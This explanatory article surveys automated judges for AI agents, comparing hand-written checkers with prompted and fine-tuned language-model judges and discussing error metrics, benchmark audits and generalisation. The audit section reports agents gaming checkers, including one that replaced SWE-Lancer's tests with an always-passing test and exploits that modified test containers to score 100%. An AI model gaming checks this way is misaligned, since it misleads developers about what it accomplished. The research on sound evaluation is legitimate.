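# Task-specific and general-purpose automated judges for AI agents: how far they generalise and what guarantees they offer

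## What is an automated judge of agents, and what makes one task-specific or general-purpose?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools or acting in an environment such as a web browser, a phone or a company database. Such a task is called an *agent workflow*. Examples include returning an item to a shop, fixing a bug in a code repository and preparing a logo in two design programs. Each attempt leaves a *trajectory*, a record of the instruction, the agent's actions and what the environment returned after each one. An *automated judge* is any procedure that reads a trajectory, or the state in which the agent left the environment, and returns a verdict or score without a person deciding the case.

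Developers use these verdicts to compare agents by success rate, to pick successful attempts as training data, and to reward an agent during reinforcement learning. People can also supply the verdicts, but they take longer. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) is a test set of recorded desktop tasks with a median length of 121 steps. Its reviewers needed 212.5 hours to check 850 items, an average of fifteen minutes each.

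Judging agents is difficult partly because a failed run can look successful. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A record that looks complete can also hide an early mistake. In one 115-step AgentHorizon recording, the instruction specifies a logo with a triangle, but the person at the keyboard draws a pentagon. The recolouring and export are then done as requested, and the result looks like finished work.

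### The main forms of judge

A *checker* is a program that tests the final state or output against fixed conditions, such as the address of the last web page, a field in a database, the contents of a file or the result of a test suite. According to Anthropic, code-based grading is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid variations that nobody anticipated.

A prompted language model needs no program for each task. It receives the instruction, some rendering of the trajectory and a request for a verdict. The practice comes from chatbot evaluation, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) first studied it systematically and named it "LLM-as-a-judge". In that study, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chat answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*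 (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated, C is the supplied context (criteria, reference answers, examples) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has no evidence beyond x, C and what the model learned in training.

Developers can also fine-tune a model to judge, which means training it further on examples with known verdicts. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM and PandaLM among the models that researchers adapted in this way for fixed evaluation settings. For agents, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, trained a small model of 4 billion parameters to read a trajectory and answer with a single word. Its score is the probability the model gives to "success" as a share of the probability it gives to either permitted answer:

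s(x) = p(SUCCESS | x) / [p(SUCCESS | x) + p(FAIL | x)]

The score runs from 0 to 1, so its users can demand more or less certainty before they accept a verdict.

An *agentic judge* is a model with tools, which can open files, query the environment or pick out particular screenshots before it decides.

### Four places where specificity sits

A judge can be specific to one evaluation in its weights, its prompt or rubric, the evidence it can access, or the labels used to set its threshold.

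Fine-tuning a model on verdicts from one kind of task adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it that training changes, to suit that task. It can also suit them to a particular use. Gan and colleagues wanted a judge that could safely discard failed attempts, so they added a second round of training that penalised rejecting a real success more heavily than accepting a failure. An off-the-shelf model has not been fitted in this way, though nobody outside its developer can be sure what its training data contained.

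Prompts vary just as widely. In the prompt printed in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a plain language-model judge is told to decide only whether the trajectory "successfully completes the given instruction", which would suit nearly any task. A *rubric*, a written list of criteria that the judge scores one by one, is usually narrower. In *Auto-Eval Judge*, Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues (2025) object that an earlier agentic judge could not be used on other datasets because it needed a list of requirements for every task as input. In their own system, a model drafts yes-or-no questions from the task description. RubricForge, the method of *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), lies in between, since it learns a rubric from the success labels of existing benchmarks.

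The evidence a judge reads can also make it task-specific. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a test set for judges of web agents, describes one judge that reads the agent's thoughts and actions along with the final page, and another, NNetNav, that reads a model-written summary of how the page changed from step to step. Each is designed for a workflow that produces that material. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) reused a judge that reads text descriptions of the screen, but they had to add a fallback to screenshots because some of their trajectories had no such text.

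Finally, a judge that returns scores can be task-specific in its threshold, the score an attempt needs to pass. NNetNav rates trajectories from 1 to 5 and uses a threshold of 4 for all tasks. Gan and colleagues instead choose the threshold using a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled trajectories from the workflow being judged.

"Task-specific" and "general-purpose" are therefore the ends of several scales, and one judge can fall at different points on each. SPA-Bench, a benchmark for phone agents, uses a two-stage judge. The first stage matches hand-annotated key components against the final screenshot, and the second calls a language model if the match is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues kept only the second stage, because the annotations exist only for SPA-Bench's tasks. They ran this stage on all six benchmarks they studied.

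### One judge from each end

The checker in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, is close to the task-specific end. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but who will take whichever option saves the most money if only one is possible. The attempt passes if the final database is identical to a stored goal state and the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the amounts the customer asked about. In the goal state, the only change is the return of the bottle from a specified order, with the refund going to a specified credit card. The same comparison code serves every τ-bench task, but people had to write a goal state for this one, which cannot be used to check a different request, and revise the customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible.

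Wang and colleagues built a deliberately simple general-purpose judge. A language model receives the instruction, the list of actions, up to 48 screenshots sampled evenly from the trajectory, and general guidance, such as to judge by the outcome and to give credit when the agent corrects its own mistake. No part of the judge refers to a particular app or task. However, it still relies on screenshots, so it would have little evidence for judging a workflow that ran entirely through database calls.

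### Measuring a judge's errors

Evaluators test a judge by comparing its verdicts with *reference labels*, which are verdicts from human experts or a trusted program that they treat as correct. Suppose 30 of 100 trajectories truly succeeded, so the *base rate*, the true share of successes, is 30%. The judge passes 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
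|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Truly failed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of successes that the judge fails, 3/30 or 10%. The *false positive rate* is the share of failures that it passes, 14/70 or 20%. *Precision* is the share of its passes that are real successes, 27/41 or 66%. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. This judge passes 20% of failures, but they make up about a third of its passes because failures outnumber successes in the set. If the base rate fell and both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall too. Lù and colleagues made precision their main measure in AgentRewardBench because a developer who trains an agent on the attempts that a judge passed also trains it on the false positives.

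*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the reference labels, here (27 + 56)/100, or 83%. A judge that failed every trajectory would still score 70%, because 70 of the 100 trajectories are failures. *Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracy on successes (90%) and on failures (80%), which gives 85%. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets 50%. Judges with similar balanced accuracy can still make different kinds of errors. On the harder tasks in the AgentHorizon results of Lù and colleagues, the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, reading the trajectory directly, has a balanced accuracy of 77.6%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working with tools, has 77.7%. Qwen passed 38.5% of the failures and rejected 6.2% of the successes, while Gemini passed 10.3% of the failures and rejected 34.4% of the successes.

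*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance using the formula κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were independent. In the example, p_o is 0.83. The judge passes 41% of trajectories and the reference labels pass 30%, so independent verdicts would both be "pass" in 0.41 × 0.30 = 0.123 of cases and both be "fail" in 0.59 × 0.70 = 0.413. Adding these gives a p_e of 0.536, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also gives a version that defines chance differently, as each rater tossing a fair coin. This makes p_e 0.5, and the same judge would score 0.66.

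All these figures describe pass-or-fail verdicts at one threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the scores behind those verdicts. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A judge that ranks every success above every failure has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5. A judge with a high AUROC can still be using a poor threshold.

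### Accuracy, validity and guarantee

The 83% in the example applies only to the 100 trajectories and their reference labels. People who rely on a judge usually want two more things from it.

One is *validity*, which means that the judge should measure what the user cares about. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls an evaluation's outcome valid if a positive result indicates that the task succeeded. A checker can run without errors and still miss this standard. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the shop's policy by returning the water bottle without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. Similarly, a wrong patch can pass a coding benchmark if the tests are incomplete.

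*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge's validity in two ways. The verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and it should change after an edit that alters the correct answer. The second check is needed because a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass the first. The paper applies the test to judges of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges were stable under at least 90% of harmless edits, they kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the correct answer. These judges assessed single claims rather than trajectories, so the numbers do not transfer to agents, but the test does. For example, AgentHorizon's failures come from pairing a recording with the instruction for a closely related task, which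 is an edit that alters the correct answer.

The other is a *guarantee*, a bound on the judge's error rate for cases it has not yet seen. Gan and colleagues write that a team wants a number that holds for the next batch of trajectories as well as the last. With a guarantee, the team might be able to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the attempts a judge rejects on its own were really successes. That claim depends on assumptions about how future cases resemble the labelled ones, and on the labels being correct. If an unconfirmed return is labelled a success, the guarantee bounds the judge's disagreement with a flawed standard. A guarantee also doesn't imply that the judge is accurate, since the proven limit on its error rate could be as high as 40%.

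A task-specific judge requires people to write goal states or label trajectories for each new evaluation. The same work lets them measure the judge's errors on that workflow and, with enough labelled cases, bound them, but the measurement doesn't apply to other workflows. A general-purpose judge can be used on a new workflow the same day, but its error rate there is unknown, because any accuracy its developers have published was measured on other tasks. A team can estimate that error rate by labelling trajectories from the new workflow. If it also uses those labels to set the judge's threshold, it makes the judge more task-specific, even though the weights and prompt stay the same.

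## Why not write a checking program for every agent task?

A checker is the most task-specific kind of judge, because its author sets the conditions for success before any agent attempts the task. Many agent benchmarks use checkers for their official scores. If developers could write an accurate checker for every workflow, they would have little need for models as judges. But checkers take a lot of skilled work to write, and audits keep finding errors in the ones that benchmarks have published.

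### How a checker reaches its verdict

A checker usually runs after the agent has stopped, and what it inspects depends on the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what the checkers inspect in several well-known benchmarks. WorkArena sets office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, and its checkers look up the records and fields the agent should have changed. OSWorld gives the agent a virtual desktop computer, and its checkers read the final state of the machine and its applications. WebArena runs its own websites, including a shop and a forum. Its checkers match the agent's answer against a stored string, look at the page address or run a small program on the page's contents. SWE-bench asks the agent to repair a bug in a real code repository, and its checker runs a set of tests on the patched code.

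A checking program gives the same verdict every time it sees the same final state, unless the test itself is unstable. Prompted models' verdicts vary a little. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark for agents that act on information in images, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran their judge three times over the same trajectories, and one agent's success rate ranged from 40.4% to 41.9%. Checking programs also need no model call, so running them on another thousand attempts usually costs very little.

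### The cost of writing one

Checking programs take work to get right before they are used. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because their tests could reject valid solutions. The review discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the rest. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. That is only about 5%, but Zhu and colleagues report that gaps in the tests left 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

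Whoever writes a checker also has to know which requirements the instruction leaves out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent handling a refund must ask for confirmation first and report afterwards. Those duties come from the company's policy, and the customer's request doesn't mention them.

Zhang and colleagues tried to automate checker writing with a system called Veritas. A coding agent writes the checker from the task statement and the initial environment, before any agent attempts the task. The coding agent receives a description of the evidence the checker will get. If that evidence includes the evaluated agent's messages and actions, the coding agent also receives a searchable library of policy rules. Nine short principles guide the writing, such as that a check should test the outcome without requiring a particular method.

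The team compared the generated checkers with the benchmarks' own, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official checkers had proved faulty. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified. It was 0.47 and 0.55 on two sets of command-line tasks that were not used to develop the system. These figures count a missing verdict as an error. The same language model, run in seven ordinary coding tools without the system's aids, scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on τ²-bench. Automation reduces the work of writing a checker, but anyone who uses the checker still has to test whether it is accurate.

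### Rejecting valid solutions and accepting wrong ones

When a checking program rejects a valid solution (a false negative), the program's author usually did not foresee that solution. The program can also accept an attempt that meets the tested condition without completing the task (a false positive).

Lù and colleagues give an example of a false negative from WebArena. The user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies in a full sentence, naming Portland and then Acadia National Park, fails because the checker accepts only the park's name.

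The checker could instead pass any reply that contains the stored string. It would then accept the full sentence, but also a list of every park the agent can name. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in both WebArena and τ-bench. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the stored answer is text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes.

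Programs that compare states have similar problems. A program that stores only one goal state can reject other valid results, and one that checks only the fields that should change will miss damage elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues recommend storing every end state that a successful agent could reach, and checking that unrelated parts of the environment stayed the same. Storing every such end state can be impossible for an open-ended task.

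### AgentRewardBench: rules and models against experts

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) measures how often both kinds of error occur with web agents. It contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, covering 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, its image-based counterpart VisualWebArena, WorkArena, the harder WorkArena++, and AssistantBench, which uses the open web. A team of six experts labelled each trajectory for whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. On a subset that a second annotator also labelled, the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time, so the reference labels are themselves somewhat uncertain.

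The benchmarks' rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% against these labels. Recall is the share of real successes that a judge passes, so the rules rejected 44.1% of the successes. In the worked example, 30 of the 100 trajectories succeeded. A checker with the same precision and recall as the rules would pass about 17 of those successes and 3 failures, giving a success rate of 20%. The judge in that example passes 41 trajectories, giving a rate of 41%.

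The success rates that Lù and colleagues measured on WebArena diverge in the same directions.

| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules understated every agent's score, by 4 points for Llama 3.3 and by 24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fixed correction would not help, because the size of the error depends on the agent. The rules even ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts had scored GPT-4o 9 points higher. The model judge overstated every agent's score and made the same ranking error.

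Lù and colleagues tested twelve language-model judges. Three came from two earlier designs, and nine used a simple prompt that asked a model the experts' three questions. None reached 70% precision over the whole set, though several exceeded it on single benchmarks. GPT-4o reading a text outline of the final page had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and NNetNav had the lowest, at 52.5%. Recall ranged from 71.5% to 89.8%, so every judge identified more of the real successes than the rules did, but also passed more failed attempts. The results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

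Many of the false passes occurred because judges relied on what the agent wrote. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the product but stopped before paying, and the GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal. A checker that looks for an order in the shop's database can't make that mistake.

The models were even worse at detecting side effects. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini different combinations of page text and screenshots, only about 7% of its side-effect warnings matched the experts' labels.

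### What audits of checkers have found

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven. They found that in 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. That agent scores 38% on the airline set, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%.

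A fault in OSWorld made scores too low instead. Many of its browser checkers locate information through HTML selectors, which identify an element by its position or label in the page's code. The live websites changed after the benchmark's release, and 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section stopped working. This lowered the measured score of UI-TARS, the leading open agent on OSWorld at the time, by 28 percentage points in that section. The checkers may have been correct when they were written, but a checker that depends on somebody else's website needs maintenance for as long as people use it.

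The 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues covers 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures, including 93 from AgentRewardBench. Two language models reviewed every trajectory, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the ones the models disagreed on. The audit found that 15.3% of the failing verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The checker had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of the trajectories, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

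These percentages are lower than the 44.1% from AgentRewardBench, but they are not directly comparable because they have a different denominator. The audit reports the share of failing verdicts that were wrong, while AgentRewardBench reports the share of real successes that the rules rejected. In the example with 100 trajectories, the checker rejects 13 of the 30 successes, or about 44%, but those 13 are only 16% of its 80 failing verdicts.

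Error rates varied with the type of check, although the samples are small. Dong and colleagues found that WebArena's checkers had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 trajectories. They found no errors in 24 trajectories checked by WorkArena's, which compare database records.

The audit looked only at failing verdicts, so WorkArena's clean result doesn't rule out false passes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looks for false passes. It makes edits in the environment, runs the benchmarks' own checkers on the result, and keeps the evidence of each confirmed failure. The paper identifies task templates with overly permissive checkers, but it doesn't measure how training on them would affect an agent. It cites another study in which making half of the training checkers too permissive cut agents' true capability by 7 points.

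An agent can also get a false pass by modifying the checker. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent without the password could still replace the tests with one that always passes, and score 100% without solving any task. Zhang and colleagues report a similar exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, because the checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify.

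In other cases the grader relies on false evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark, that reports writing a record when it has written nothing, and the grader accepts that report as evidence. The paper does not claim that this changed any published score.

Developers can catch many of these faults by testing a checker before they use it. Zhang and colleagues used an official checker's verdicts as labels only for tasks that had passed a series of tests. Depending on the benchmark, the checker might have to accept a reference solution, reject some of the other attempts, or give the same verdicts on three runs. Another test deletes one condition from the checker to see whether the verdict on any attempt changes. If none does, the attempts cannot show that the condition works.

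*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild working software, reports 28 defects in its own checkers, including 24 false negatives and 2 false positives. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model. Some checkers demanded more precision than anyone could reach by following the specification, which the team discovered by solving each case as instructed and recording the error. When several independently generated programs agreed with one another but not with the checker, the team investigated the checker first.

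### Combining programs with judges

Some benchmarks from 2026 use programs to check the state of the environment and a language model to judge the rest. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 397 tasks in which an agent works with a simulated person, in areas such as retail, coding and bargaining. Each task lists the checks an attempt must pass to succeed. Programs check the final state and the actions taken. GPT-4.1 reads the record and judges each requirement written as a sentence, with instructions to fail any that is only partly satisfied or lacks evidence.

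This design can also cover the gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledged in τ-bench, where an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm. HAS-Bench keeps a register of protected actions and logs each human approval. On 35 tasks that depend on authorisation, a program fails any attempt where the agent took a protected action without a matching approval. Because the environment records approvals as events, the program can check for them without a model having to interpret the conversation.

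The division is less clear elsewhere in the benchmark. The judge's instructions for coding tasks are to read the code and decide whether it is free of obvious runtime errors, which a program could check by running it.

MM-ToolSandbox gives its judge a much larger role. The benchmark's main success rate comes from a model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which decides whether the agent completed the task, followed the details of the instruction, used its tools validly, avoided side effects and reported accurate information. An attempt must satisfy all five criteria. The prompt instructs the judge to trust tool results and database records over the agent's own statements. A program also scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by comparing the changes in the database with those the task called for. It requires exact matches for identifiers and gives partial credit for similar text, but the score drops to zero if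 the agent altered a table that should have stayed unchanged.

The two measures often disagree. Among attempts that scored at least 0.8 on the database comparison, the judge failed 52% of those by GPT-5.4 and 48% of those by Claude 4.5 Opus. Ma and colleagues attribute this to wrong details, inaccurate information and side effects, which can still leave an attempt with a high score when partial credit is given. A misread name, for example, may lower the score only slightly, although the user would consider the task failed.

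To test the judge, three experts labelled 100 trajectories using the same database differences and success criteria that the judge receives. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 86% of the time. It was stricter than the experts, passing 2 of the 56 failures (4%) and rejecting 12 of the 44 successes (27%). Access to the database changes may have helped, but the study did not test the judge without them. Results also varied by model. An open Qwen model with the same prompt passed 18% of the failures and rejected only 7% of the successes.

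*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gives a reason to use a program to check any well-defined condition. The researchers took six valid records of computer-network operations and made 24 altered copies, each with one of four types of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a monitoring summary presented as raw device output. Two model judges, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24. A short rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six originals. The researchers had written its rules for those four types of defect, so the experiment did not test whether it would catch defects that nobody had anticipated.

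A program can check a requirement that someone has stated in advance and that leaves a reliable trace in the environment, such as a refund to the right card or an approval before a payment. Programs are much less useful for deciding whether an unexpected answer means the same as the stored one, or whether an agent explained a policy correctly. Some tasks have no goal state to store. For example, the judge's instructions for HAS-Bench's research tasks require output that is "grounded, specific, and methodologically actionable", and a person or a model has to decide whether a proposal meets that description.

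## Why does a judge trained for one evaluation lose accuracy on another?

When no program can check whether an agent's attempt succeeded, a developer can train a model to judge it. Such a judge often matches much larger models on new cases from the evaluation it was trained on, but it can do far worse on a different evaluation, sometimes worse than guessing. This is because training fits the judge to whatever predicts the verdict in one set of examples, and another set can differ in many ways.

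### How developers fine-tune a judge

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for training a judge. Developers collect examples, each with an instruction, one or more responses, and a verdict from people or a stronger model. They put the instruction and responses into a fixed prompt that specifies the form of the verdict. The judge either picks the better of two responses (*pairwise selection*) or scores a single response (*pointwise grading*). The developers then train the model to reproduce the verdicts, sometimes with an explanation.

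This training, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce a loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the completed prompt, y_t is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the target answer, and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. The loss is low when the model gives the correct verdict a high probability, regardless of how it reaches that verdict. If failed attempts in the training data tend to be short, the model can reduce its loss by marking short attempts as failures.

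When a judge evaluates an agent, the response it judges is a trajectory. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge attempts at fixing issues in code repositories, with unit test results as labels. They first fine-tuned it to write an analysis before its verdict, using 10,390 analyses of individual attempts that GPT-5.5 wrote by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same issue. They then used reinforcement learning on the other training attempts, with a reward of +1 when the verdict matched the tests and −1 when it did not. On 43,445 attempts at issues held out of training, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning.

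Because 66% of those attempts were successes, a judge that passed every attempt would also have scored 66%. The original model nearly did that, identifying only 51 of the 14,704 failures. The final model identified 64% of them.

Accuracy also differed between the three collections of tasks in the data. It was 82% on SWE-smith, 78% on SWE-rebench and 62% on R2E-Gym, where marking every attempt as a pass would have scored 68%. All three collections were in the training data, and the same agent model and software produced every attempt. A judge with reasonable overall accuracy can therefore do worse than passing every attempt on some of the tasks it was trained for. Hu and Chong suggest that accuracy may have been lower on R2E-Gym because it made up a smaller share of the data.

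### What can change between evaluations

Suppose a team trains a judge on customer-service conversations in which an agent handles returns for a shop. The judge reads a record x, and the correct verdict is y. Training fits the judge to p(y | x), the probability of each verdict given the record, in the shop's data. Another evaluation can differ in at least five ways.

A judge may lose accuracy because the new evaluation's inputs differ from those it was trained on. A judge trained on product returns might be given flight changes, or returns handled by a newer agent that writes longer and more confident messages. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by giving questions and responses their own distributions, so that researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed. In either case, the rule for a correct verdict may be unchanged,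 but the judge has seen few examples like the new ones.

A judge can lose accuracy because the agent's success rate differs between evaluations, even if successes and failures each look the same as before. Suppose half the training conversations were successes, and the judge gives a conversation a score of 0.8. If its scores are accurate probabilities, the odds of success are 4 to 1. If the same conversation came from an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time, the starting odds would be 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds of success would be 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The judge would still give it 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass it, although it probably failed.

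The definition of success can also differ between evaluations. If the training labels came from comparing databases, the judge learns to pass unconfirmed returns, but an evaluation that enforces the shop's policy would fail them. More training data from the first evaluation would only make the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

A judge can lose accuracy when the format of its verdict changes, even if the conversations stay the same. If a judge was trained to choose the better of two conversations and is then asked to pass or fail a single one, it has to apply an absolute standard that its training never required.

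Finally, the new evaluation may show the judge different evidence. The training records might include every database response, while the new ones contain only the agent's messages or a summary. The outcome of the return is the same, but the line that shows it may be missing. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) studies whether a verdict supported by the full run remains reliable when the judge sees a different view of the same run.

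Moving from one benchmark to another usually changes several of these factors at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a drop in accuracy.

### Four judges on one another's tests

In the first systematic study of the problem, Huang and colleagues tested four published judges of chatbot answers, all built on open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores one answer, and Auto-J can do either. Each had done about as well as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on a test set built like its own training data. The researchers ran every judge on all four test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible.

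| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The first three tests use pairwise selection, and their figures are the share of verdicts that match the labels. Prometheus's test uses pointwise grading, and its figures are correlations with the reference scores.

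JudgeLM's accuracy drops from 82.4% on its own test to 68.2% on PandaLM's, but PandaLM's test is also harder. PandaLM itself scores only 69.0% on that test, and Auto-J scores higher. The gap between JudgeLM and GPT-4 is a fairer measure, and it grows from 1.9 points to 7.6. The real growth may be larger, because GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test and so had an advantage on it.

The change of format lowered performance much more. Prometheus had a higher correlation than GPT-4 on its own test, but when it chose between two answers from JudgeLM's test, it was right only 24.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, so much of the loss came from the unfamiliar format. In the other direction, JudgeLM and PandaLM had correlations of only about 0.4 when they gave scores.

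All four judges had trained on single exchanges. On MT-Bench, where conversations have several turns, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

The worst results came from LLMBar, which tests whether judges prefer style to substance. In its adversarial pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not but is longer, more fluent or otherwise more polished. Guessing would score 50%. Across the four adversarial sets, the fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, and GPT-4 between 64.2% and 76.6%. Scores far below 50% mean that the judges were systematically choosing the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned judges may have relied on superficial features to do well on the evaluations they were trained for. More polished answers were probably also better in the training data, and LLMBar reverses that relationship.

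### A classifier fitted to one dataset

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned each language model into a "task-specific classifier", which sorts inputs from one dataset into that dataset's labels and has largely stopped following other instructions.

To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data: Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which wrote its verdict as text; Vicuna with a new final layer that produced the label directly; and DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's test, the three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, practically the same as JudgeLM. On PandaLM's test, they scored 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3%, all higher than PandaLM. DeBERTa fell clearly behind only on Auto-J's test, where it scored 31.7% against 47.6% for the text-writing model, possibly because it can read only 512 tokens and many of that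 test's inputs are longer.

The three trained models also gave similar verdicts on JudgeLM's test. With one model's verdicts as the reference, any two of them had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 83 to 85, while each had an F1 of about 65 with GPT-4. Having the same training data mattered more for agreement than having the same architecture.

A small classifier's success shows that the judges' own tests did not require a language model's general abilities. Other experiments in the study suggest that the fine-tuned judges had lost those abilities, which the classifier's success alone doesn't show. On a set of questions about factual accuracy, Auto-J scored 59.6% with its original prompt and 58.3% with one written for that task, while GPT-4 scored 72.5%. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their usual output format even when the prompt required an explanation before the verdict.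 Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which can help an ordinary model, cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

The loss was only partial, and an adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety dataset from 71.8% to 86.9%. The judges were small models from 2023 that assessed chat answers, so the figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy a modern agent judge would lose. The study's main lesson is that testing a judge on the evaluation it was trained for could not distinguish a judge with a general understanding of quality from a small classifier fitted to the same labels.

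### Training methods meant to preserve generality

If a fixed prompt and a narrow dataset cause the loss of accuracy, one remedy is to vary both. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) automatically rewrote their judging prompts with different roles, criteria and output styles. They used GPT-4o to write step-by-step judgments and kept those that picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation. They also mixed in ordinary chat data, about one part to four parts of judging data, so that the model would keep its other skills.

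After fine-tuning on this mixture, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a correct judgment more probable relative to an incorrect one for the same input. They applied DPO to cases that GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly and consistently. The final judge, with 32 billion parameters, scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a collection of pairwise tests, compared with 87.0% for the standard instruction-following version of the same model. The judge also did about as well as that version on general chat benchmarks, so it could still do more than classify.

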